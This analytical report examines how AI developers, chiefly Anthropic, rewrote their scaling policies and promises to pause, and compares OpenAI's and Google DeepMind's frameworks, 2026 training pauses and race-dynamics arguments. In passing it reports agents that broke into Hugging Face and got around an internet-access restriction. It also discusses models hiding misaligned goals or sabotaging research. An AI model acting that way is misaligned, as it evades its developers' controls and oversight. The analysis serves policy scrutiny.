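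Microsoft's decision was easier than Anthropic's. Microsoft cut off one unit of a foreign ministry, kept its other Israeli contracts and faced no comparable punishment from its own government. It also had better information, because the data sat in its own commercial data centres and generated storage and billing records. Anthropic hands its model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, which runs it on systems that Anthropic can't inspect. A source who told a journalist about the model's use on a classified network would also risk prison.

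A supplier can still learn something from its business partners, as the unnamed executive's remark to the software vendor suggests. But Michael cited that remark as one reason for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, so other suppliers have good reason not to ask theirs. Engineers with security clearances, like those OpenAI has placed with the Pentagon, may see more.

A government official outside the chain of command, such as the Pentagon's inspector general, could check for breaches without giving a company any say over operations. That official could start with Claude Gov's risk scores, which the system already records and which only the supplier can't read.

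## Promises to pause, and how they were rewritten

The red lines that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon restrict a customer, but the company has also published a restriction on its own main business, training ever more capable models. In the September 2023 first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to stop if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. Nine months later, it announced that it had delayed training a new model anyway.

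### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. ASL-2 applied to the Claude models of 2023, and ASL-3 was the next step up. For biological weapons, the commitment worked like this:

1. Anthropic names a capability that would make its current safeguards inadequate, in this case a model's ability to give substantial help to somebody who wants to build such a weapon.
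2. It tests its models for that capability at fixed intervals. Under the first version, it had to test again whenever effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and after every three months of improvements to a finished model.
3. If a model has the capability, Anthropic must put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, including filters and protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
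4. If the safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic pauses training and release until they are.

A model might become dangerous between two rounds of tests, so the policy also called for a sixfold buffer. If testers can show that a model would need at least six times its present effective compute to become dangerous, it should still be safe at the next tests, which come at four times. But this works only if the testers can predict what a much larger model will be able to do.

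In October 2024, Anthropic admitted to a late evaluation and weak test methods. It also reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It relied on observation and rough forecasts instead, and judged the risk minimal. This lapse matters more than the late evaluation because a company can finish its tests on time next year, but nobody yet knew how to measure the buffer.

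A promise to pause doesn't restrict a company until a model crosses a threshold, so even people who doubt that AI will soon be dangerous can agree to it. Anthropic hoped that its promise would push staff to build safeguards quickly, because products couldn't launch without them, and that other companies would copy the idea. It also expected a crossed threshold to alert governments and persuade them to act.

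By Anthropic's own account, the need to meet its ASL-3 standard led it to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, as it had hoped. It activated the standard in May 2025. The policy was much less effective at alerting others to the risk. Claude came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to establish that it was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such a trial can finish. The company applied the safeguards as a precaution and found that its uncertainty gave others little reason to act.

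### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

Anthropic kept the basic promise in every 2024 and 2025 version of the policy but changed the terms a good deal. In the summary of version 2.2, it still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable.

Version 2.0, of October 2024, replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates. A model that could copy itself and keep itself running would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards under version 1.0, but triggered only further tests and faster preparation under version 2.0. Anthropic explained that it no longer thought these abilities, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3. This was a reversal, since Anthropic could now go ahead with a model that the old text would have held back. Anthropic made the policy stricter in other ways,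 adding a threshold for models that speed up AI research and requiring itself to argue that a model was well short of every threshold instead of just running prescribed tests.

Anthropic also widened an exception based on competitors' actions. The first version of its policy let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, as GovAI points out. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The promise to pause now depended on what competitors did, but this condition was in a footnote, and many readers still treated the promise as binding.

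Version 2.1, of March 2025, dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Under that promise, ASL-4 tests had to exist by the time Anthropic had ASL-3 models. This was meant to prevent a company from building a model before deciding what would count as dangerous. Anthropic called the requirement an "unnecessary complexity", saying that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It activated ASL-3 less than two months later. GovAI notes that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards.

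Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the security standard in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people that ASL-3 had to stop. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote. It reasoned that a biological catastrophe would require many people to have an unguarded model, that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That ranking of the two dangers is reasonable, but one employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give many people an unguarded model. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic could have met the earlier standard that month. If it couldn't,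 the policy would have required it to hold the model back without the edit.

### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in version 3.0 and removed the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work at Anthropic, said the biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Anthropic's main reason was that if one company pauses alone, less careful competitors may take the lead.

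The rewrite also removed the threshold that Anthropic was closest to crossing. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but conceded that it was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The threshold that replaced it two weeks later is much harder to reach, because it requires a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In Anthropic's defence, it had already begun to publish sabotage risk reports for its most capable models without waiting for them to cross the old threshold, and it has continued to publish similar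 analyses.

For each of four thresholds, the new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
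| Helping expert teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Apply the same protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that can stop most state-backed theft |
| Sabotaging the work of an AI company that relies on the model | Describe the model's abilities, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the model won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
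| Automating or dramatically speeding up research | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, and tests of the model's behaviour | Strong arguments covering attacks by leading states, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals |

Anthropic's plan mostly lists activities, while the recommendations describe results. The old policy committed Anthropic to a result, since the company could not continue until the risk was acceptable. Under the new policy, Anthropic can complete every item in its plan, find that the risk is still high, and continue anyway. It expects to meet the industry standard for the first and third capabilities but does not guarantee that it will.

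One of the replacements is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public but non-binding goals. Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it couldn't achieve it. Critics could fairly ask whether Anthropic had just done that to the old policy, since one of its stated reasons for the rewrite was that the higher safety levels were very hard to meet alone.

Risk Reports, due every three to six months, are the other main addition. They cover publicly released models and some that only Anthropic's staff use. Each must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and must acknowledge high risk even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a long argument built from numbered claims. It claims that severe hidden misalignment, meaning a model that secretly pursues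 harmful goals in all situations, is "very unlikely", and that if such a model existed, Anthropic's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Outsiders can learn more about the company's thinking from this than from the old thresholds, but the report doesn't commit Anthropic to any action if one of the claims turns out to be wrong.

The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one at the automated research threshold) and its public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a nearly complete text. They have 30 days to publish their view and may criticise the company, but they can't stop it from doing anything.

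### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic must still delay a highly capable model. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence indicates that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, strong evidence indicates that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, and Anthropic must delay until it matches them. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up but does not necessarily have to delay.

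Neither situation covers a close race with a careless competitor, which Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. Amodei estimates that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless a few months counts as a "significant lead", the first situation will seldom arise. The second can't arise while any competitor with such a model falls short on safety.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and by version 3.4 it wrote that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Version 3.2 strengthened the weakest part of the February text by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for the deadlier class of chemical and biological weapons.

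Anthropic defined the automated research threshold more precisely in version 3.1 and again in 3.4. The threshold is now crossed only if overall progress in AI capabilities becomes dramatically faster than it was. If progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI tools, and the tools kept it at the usual speed, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, even though AI had doubled the pace of its own development. Anthropic argues, correctly, that a steady trend gives less reason to expect an explosion in capabilities. But the definition also means that a company can come to depend on AI for much of its progress without crossing the threshold.

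In November 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. The reviewers attributed much of the increase to AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This doubling is not the same as the one in the threshold, because METR looked at a narrower set of abilities and compared them with the previous year, not with 2018 to 2024. The same month, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to an AI-written summary, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The automated research provisions are the most likely candidate, though a second-hand summary is weak evidence.

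### How outsiders judged the rewrite

GovAI's researchers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, disliked version 3.0 at first and came to see it more favourably. They considered three things Anthropic could have done:

- keep the promise and actually pause, at the risk of falling behind;
- keep the promise but use the exception for competitors, which would tempt the company to understate how much its own models added to the risk;
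- drop the promise and explain why.

They preferred the third because they thought it better to be honest than to keep a commitment Anthropic wouldn't follow. They also noted that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could be very expensive. That incentive was real, although Anthropic resisted it at least once, when it activated ASL-3 without being sure it had to.

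Their preference depends on a prediction that Anthropic would not have paused. If that is right, the old promise misled people, and Williams and Freund do criticise Anthropic for not correcting the impression that it was binding. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, while a report that admits high risk and then justifies going ahead would attract much less attention. They worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

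Chris Painter, METR's policy director, read a draft. He told TIME that the change was understandable but a bad sign for the world, because it suggested that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models. He also feared that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that alarmed anyone.

Other critics were harsher. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed the end of Anthropic's unilateral commitment to stop among actions he thought contradicted the company's image. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, including strict biological filters and a delay to the Mythos model.

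Williams and Freund argued that if the problem is competition between companies, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. In June 2026 Amodei did call for mandatory tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Calvin thought a draft bill that Anthropic later shared with Congress would override important state laws and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

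### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works similarly to Anthropic's early policy. The April 2025 version tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

The same version lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are more demanding than those in Anthropic's old footnote, and OpenAI put them in the main text.

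OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs. Under the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could not release a model whose persuasion risk remained high after safeguards. It now deals with persuasion through its usage policy and its rules for model behaviour, and the framework no longer prevents the release of such a model. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework.

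Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework sets "critical capability levels" and recommends protections against theft and misuse for each. In the February 2025 version, released with the post that deleted the pledge on weapons, Google described these protections as recommendations for the industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Google openly made this change from a company's promise to advice for the whole industry, and Anthropic made much the same change a year later. Google later added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks, after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own list.

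### Pausing without a promise

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused other training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got around a restriction on internet access. It then halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

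These pauses came after things had gone wrong. They may also have been partly required. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and in August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Grande (2026) reported that on 30 November the leaders of both companies cited their own voluntary pauses while calling for tighter rules.

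Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of development, and that the United States seek cooperation with China. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" but announced that Anthropic had slowed down.

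Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Alignment is how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic therefore moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January.

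Anthropic used the time for expensive safety and security work. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable models.

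Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will know when training starts. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It adds that new Claude models came out on schedule in September and November. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a serious loss, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

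### What the old promise would have added

The pauses weaken the prediction that a company in a close race will never stop on its own. Anthropic had paused even before it had a scaling policy. Amodei told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. In 2026 it held Mythos back from February to June, which Amodei thought had probably used up a good part of its lead of several months.

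But Anthropic wanted these delays and could tolerate them. Six weeks is a small part of the six-to-twelve-month gap that Amodei usually estimates between US companies and their Chinese competitors. The 2023 promise had no time limit, so if a required safeguard had taken two years to build, Anthropic would have had to wait or use its exception for competitors. The promise would have mattered most when the company badly wanted to continue, and none of the 2026 pauses is known to have been such a case.

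When a pause is at the company's discretion, a decision not to pause also leaves no evidence. In November, Anthropic followed the old steps on a small scale when it set a standard, found that it fell short and delayed. But it had set the standard itself shortly before, and outsiders can't check whether it had ever gone ahead in similar circumstances. Under the old policy, they could at least compare a new model's published test results with a threshold written in advance, even if the tests turned out to be ambiguous.

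Amodei still promises to stop if Anthropic comes to believe that AI can't be built safely. This condition depends entirely on the company's beliefs, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts his optimism without arguing for it. But in his own essay, Amodei also asks Congress for a law "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety. This is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023, except that the law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, and a regulator would decide when a company had to stop.

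## The reasons companies give, and whether they hold

When AI companies loosen a limit, they usually make at least one of four arguments: that less careful rivals would otherwise set the pace, that democracies need the best military technology, that elected governments should decide which uses are lawful, and that the old rule no longer fits. Critics more often attribute the change to contracts, competition and political pressure. Both can be right, because an argument can be sound even if it isn't why the company made the change.

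### Less careful rivals would set the pace

Anthropic relied on this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. The argument runs as follows:

1. Other companies will keep developing powerful AI even if a careful company stops.
2. Those companies take fewer precautions.
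3. A company that stops loses its place at the frontier, and with it the ability to do safety research there and to influence others.
4. Therefore, a careful company that stops alone makes the world more dangerous.

Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI did pause in September 2026. It said that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage and asked for common standards so that cautious companies wouldn't lose out, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The first premise is true if even one capable rival keeps going.

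The claim that rivals are less careful is convenient for any company that makes it. If every lab considers itself the careful one, they can all use the argument to justify continuing. Some labs probably are less careful than others, but a company that relies on this argument should let outsiders compare its safeguards with its rivals'.

How much a company loses by stopping depends on how long it stops. It may lose little in six weeks, but Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the higher safety levels in Anthropic's old policy could have required a much longer halt. Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, saw no plausible way to protect Anthropic's models from state-backed attackers in time without pausing, "potentially for years", or slowing down about as much.

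The argument also has an unstated premise, that stopping wouldn't persuade governments or rivals to act. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the conclusion depends on this premise. Suppose a careful lab's work carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, its rival's carries a 6% risk, and each risk is weighted by that lab's share of frontier development.

- If both labs continue with equal shares, the risk is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 6% = 4%.
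- If the careful lab pauses and its share falls to 20%, the risk is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.2%.
- If the pause has a probability *q* of bringing rules that cut the risk to 2%, the expected risk is *q* × 2% + (1 − *q*) × 5.2%. This is below 4% once *q* exceeds 1.2 ÷ 3.2, or 0.375.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Changed assumption (all figures illustrative) | Pausing wins once *q* exceeds |
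|---|---|
| None | 0.375 |
| The pause cuts the careful lab's share only to 40% | 0.17 |
| The pause cuts the careful lab's share to nothing | 0.50 |
| The rival's risk is 20%, not 6% | 0.375 |
| The new rules cut the risk only to 3% | 0.55 |
| The rival, under less pressure, cuts its own risk to 4.5% | 0 |

How careless the rival is doesn't affect the threshold. A more dangerous rival makes a failed pause worse, but it also makes successful rules more valuable, and the two effects cancel out. Even a lab that would lose its whole share should pause if it thinks the chance of good rules is better than even. So within this model the result depends mainly on *q*, and a company can't justify continuing just by showing that its rivals are reckless.

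Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can make the risks more acute. If so, a careful lab that stays in the race may add to the pressure that makes its rivals careless.

Karnofsky thinks *q* is low. He expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't convince others that they are dangerous, and he fears that a pause during that time would look like a false alarm. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic points out that California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks somewhat like the ones companies first adopted voluntarily, but Karnofsky acknowledges that no government has come close to requiring pauses. There were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). No leading lab has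 yet paused for long while telling the public that its models were too dangerous to keep developing, so nobody has really tested *q*.

A weighted average also assumes that the careful lab's work displaces its rival's. That may be true of sales, since a customer who buys Claude may not buy a riskier model. But if the rival would train the same models anyway, the two risks roughly add up, to 8% while both labs work and 6% if the careful one stops. Pausing is then safer even if it brings no rules. Anthropic's best reply is that its example makes other companies safer, and it notes that some have adopted filters against biological weapons similar to its own. When the risks are added, continuing is safer if the rival's risk would exceed 8% without that example.

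### What rival labs can promise each other

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' position using a term from game theory. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both held back than if they both raced. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is lab A's payoff and the second is lab B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

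| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In an *assurance game*, each lab would hold back if it were sure the other would too, and it races only because it fears being left behind.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab gains 1 by racing whether or not its rival holds back. Mutual promises don't change that, because each lab gains by breaking its own. Holding back becomes the better choice if a law or an enforceable contract penalizes a racing lab by more than 1. An unconditional promise to pause does worst in this game, because the rival's best response is to race.

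In the assurance game, neither lab gains by breaking a mutual promise. With these payoffs, a lab should hold back once it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. A conditional promise ("we will hold back if you do") can therefore work without any penalty if each lab can check on the other. Anthropic's current policy contains promises of this type, and its proposed embedded evaluators could check whether they are kept. Even an unconditional promise works in this game if the rival believes it.

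There is some evidence that the labs are in an assurance game. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a letter about being able to slow development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September. But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone to slow down, so these endorsements prove little. A lab that kept holding back when it knew it could overtake a paused rival would be much better evidence.

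Karnofsky rejected the prisoner's dilemma for a different reason. In February 2026 he wrote that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause by a competitor "as an opportunity rather than a warning", and he doubted that the race was a coordination problem. He added that this could change. If those companies prefer a race to a joint halt, neither table describes them, and only enforcement would stop them.

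The labs also face a legal obstacle, because competitors who agree to slow down may be colluding like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to the news site UA.News. The labs may therefore need legislation even if they trust one another.

### Democracies should lead

Google appealed to democratic leadership when it removed its ban on weapons work, and Meta made a similar case for its defence exemption. Written out in full, the argument is:

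1. AI will give armed forces an important advantage.
2. Authoritarian governments will obtain it for theirs.
3. Democracies are less likely to use that advantage for conquest or repression.
4. Therefore, AI companies in democracies should supply their own armed forces with the best systems.

Anthropic gave unreliability as its reason for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons, and an unreliable system gives armed forces no advantage. But this objection applies only to some uses, because armed forces can benefit from AI in translation, maintenance and intelligence analysis long before they can trust it to choose targets.

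Countries could agree to limit AI systems, so authoritarian governments won't inevitably build ever stronger ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and limit dangerous research. Verification is central to their proposal because the parties don't trust each other. But no such agreement exists, and a defence ministry has to plan without one.

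The third premise draws the sharpest objection. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* points out that authoritarian rule is internal to a country and doesn't by itself make that country a threat to others. The essay also notes that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from their government's use of AI. A defender can reply that without free elections or an independent press, fewer people can stop a government from misusing a weapon. That is reasonable, but it supports a claim about risk, which a company should back with evidence of how the particular government behaves abroad.

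Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that a company should drop its limits. Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with a model for intelligence and military work while keeping two restrictions, one of them on surveillance of Americans. Watching its own citizens does little to help a democracy keep up with China's army. Google also wrote that democracies should lead "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". Those values favor keeping a limit on surveillance over deleting it.

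### Elected governments should decide

An all-lawful-purposes clause, like the one in OpenAI's Pentagon contract, needs a different defence:

1. Decisions about force and surveillance require democratic authority.
2. Elected governments have that authority, and the law records what they have decided.
3. A supplier that forbids lawful uses replaces the government's judgment with its own.
4. Therefore, a supplier should let the government use its product for anything lawful.

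The first premise is hard to dispute, but a government's authority to do something doesn't oblige every company to help. Several drug makers, for example, refuse to sell their products for executions even where execution is lawful. Supporters can answer that national defence is different, because a state that can't equip its army can't protect anyone, including the company.

The second premise is weaker. A use of AI may be lawful only because legislators have never considered it, and then its legality isn't evidence of what voters want. Pentagon policy, which decides much of what OpenAI's contract allows, can also change without a vote in Congress. Still, Pentagon officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to an elected president, and Congress can overrule them.

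A supplier that declines a contract leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, so the claim that it is replacing the government's judgment is weak. In 2026 the Pentagon had several other suppliers. The claim would be much stronger if one company's models were far better than anyone else's, because that company's refusal would then effectively settle national policy.

In a June 2026 report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI made the broader claim that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms" for AI, and that private companies shouldn't act alone. A company can believe this and still keep stricter limits of its own until the rules exist. The principle supports passing laws about military AI much more than it supports signing a contract that permits whatever current law doesn't prohibit.

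### The old rule no longer fits

Companies also argue from experience:

1. The people who wrote the old rule didn't know what we know now.
2. We can now see that the rule does harm or fails to achieve its purpose.
3. The new rule serves that purpose better.
4. Therefore, the company should replace the old rule.

Anthropic wrote that language models were "essentially chat interfaces" when it published its first scaling policy, and that it deliberately left the higher safety levels mostly undefined. But the problem it later gave as its main reason for rewriting the policy was already known in 2023. That year, METR's introduction to such policies, which Karnofsky helped to develop, raised the possibility that careful companies would slow down while "others rush forward", and recommended an exception for that case.

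Karnofsky also learned that tests don't show when a model becomes dangerous as clearly as he had expected, and that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought. As an example, he says the old policy pushed Anthropic to concentrate on limiting how much data can leave its systems, which makes a model's weights harder to steal. He considers these limits a reasonable bet, but worries that concentrating on them led Anthropic to neglect ordinary security.

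New knowledge can justify tightening a rule as well as loosening it. Google justified its 2025 edit partly by noting how far AI had spread since 2018, but a more powerful and more common technology could equally justify stricter limits on weapons. Google removed the weapons clause without replacing it, so it can't claim that a new rule serves the old purpose better.

Anthropic has a better case, because it replaced its promise with Risk Reports and public goals. People disagree about whether these serve the same purpose. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader argued that the old text clearly read as unconditional, so making the policy conditional was a "massive" change. Karnofsky answers that no company could have kept the risk low alone, so the old rule couldn't have served its purpose either.

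### Promises that cost money late

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described *time inconsistency*, in which a plan can be the best one to announce today but not the best one to carry out when the time comes. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. If people build there anyway, the government will probably protect them. People who expect this ignore the announcement.

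A safety promise has the same weakness. It earns the company trust from recruits, customers and legislators early on, but costs money later, when a model turns out to be dangerous. By then the company has had much of the benefit and can avoid that cost by revising the promise. If it can revise freely, the promise is weakest when somebody needs it. The people in charge may also have changed. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made its original commitments.

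The economist Thomas Schelling explained why removing one's own options can be an advantage. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who sees this will take its threat to fight more seriously. Many readers took Anthropic's promise to pause as a similar commitment. Karnofsky says they misread it, although he holds Anthropic responsible for the impression. He had expected such policies to work because a company that publicly sets itself a standard will try hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing it.

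The embarrassment of breaking a promise can be enough to make a company do moderately difficult work. It helped get Anthropic's biological weapons filters built, which required work from many busy teams. It is much less likely to make a company stop for years, and Anthropic withdrew that part of its promise before it had to decide whether to keep it.

A company can also weaken a promise without rewording it, if the company itself decides whether the promise's condition has been met. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the capabilities that would have triggered a pause. He doesn't think the company's decisions were unreasonable, but a firmer promise would have increased that pressure. A binding promise therefore does little good unless someone outside the company judges the tests.

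A serious argument against binding a company too tightly is that a rule nobody can revise may commit it to a mistake, and AI changes so quickly that some rules will be mistakes. Staff may then obey the letter of a rule they consider pointless, or spend effort on it that would have done more good elsewhere. Karnofsky wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons" without making every change hard.

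A company can make a rule harder to loosen without making it permanent. It could require an independent body's consent before loosening the rule, or delay any loosening for a year after announcing it. With a delay, the company has to decide before it knows exactly how burdensome the old rule would be. Anthropic did act early in one sense, because it revised its policy before reaching the higher safety levels. However, its leaders already saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years, so they had a fair idea of the burden.

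### Telling a reason from a motive

The rival explanation is that companies change their limits to win contracts, keep up with competitors or please a government, and come up with the arguments afterwards. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the race to slow down. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but doesn't want Amodei to decide the pace.

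Critics rely most on timing as evidence. Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025) noted that Google dropped its weapons pledge a few weeks after its chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. Trump had also just revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. This timing is consistent with political pressure, but also with Google having wanted the change for years and expecting less criticism now. Dated internal drafts could help show which explanation is right. Anthropic's rewrite appeared on the day Hegseth issued his ultimatum, but Karnofsky says he had been pushing for it for about a year, since long before that dispute. If drafts confirm this, the shared date is weak evidence that the ultimatum caused the rewrite.

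The scope of a change is often easier to check. When a change goes much further than the stated reason requires, something else probably influenced it. For example, OpenAI's wish to work on cyber defence explains an exception for cyber defence, but not the removal of the words "military and warfare".

Another test of a company's argument is what it does when that argument costs it money. In the same week that Anthropic loosened its scaling policy, it refused the Pentagon's terms at great expense. If Anthropic had simply been giving in to Hegseth, it would have accepted those terms, so political pressure is a poor explanation for the policy change. Competition remains a good explanation, and it is nearly the same as the reason Anthropic openly gives, that it doesn't want to fall behind.

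Its training delay in November 2026 is more ambiguous evidence, because a pause can be both sincere and profitable. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argued that a slower race would help the labs financially, since each new generation of models costs far more than the last.

A company that cites competition as its reason for dropping limits should restore them when its rivals accept the same ones. Anthropic has written down some conditions under which it would match its competitors' precautions, but Google has named no conditions for restoring its pledge on weapons. A company that had objected only to unfair competition would have no reason to oppose a law that bound every lab equally.

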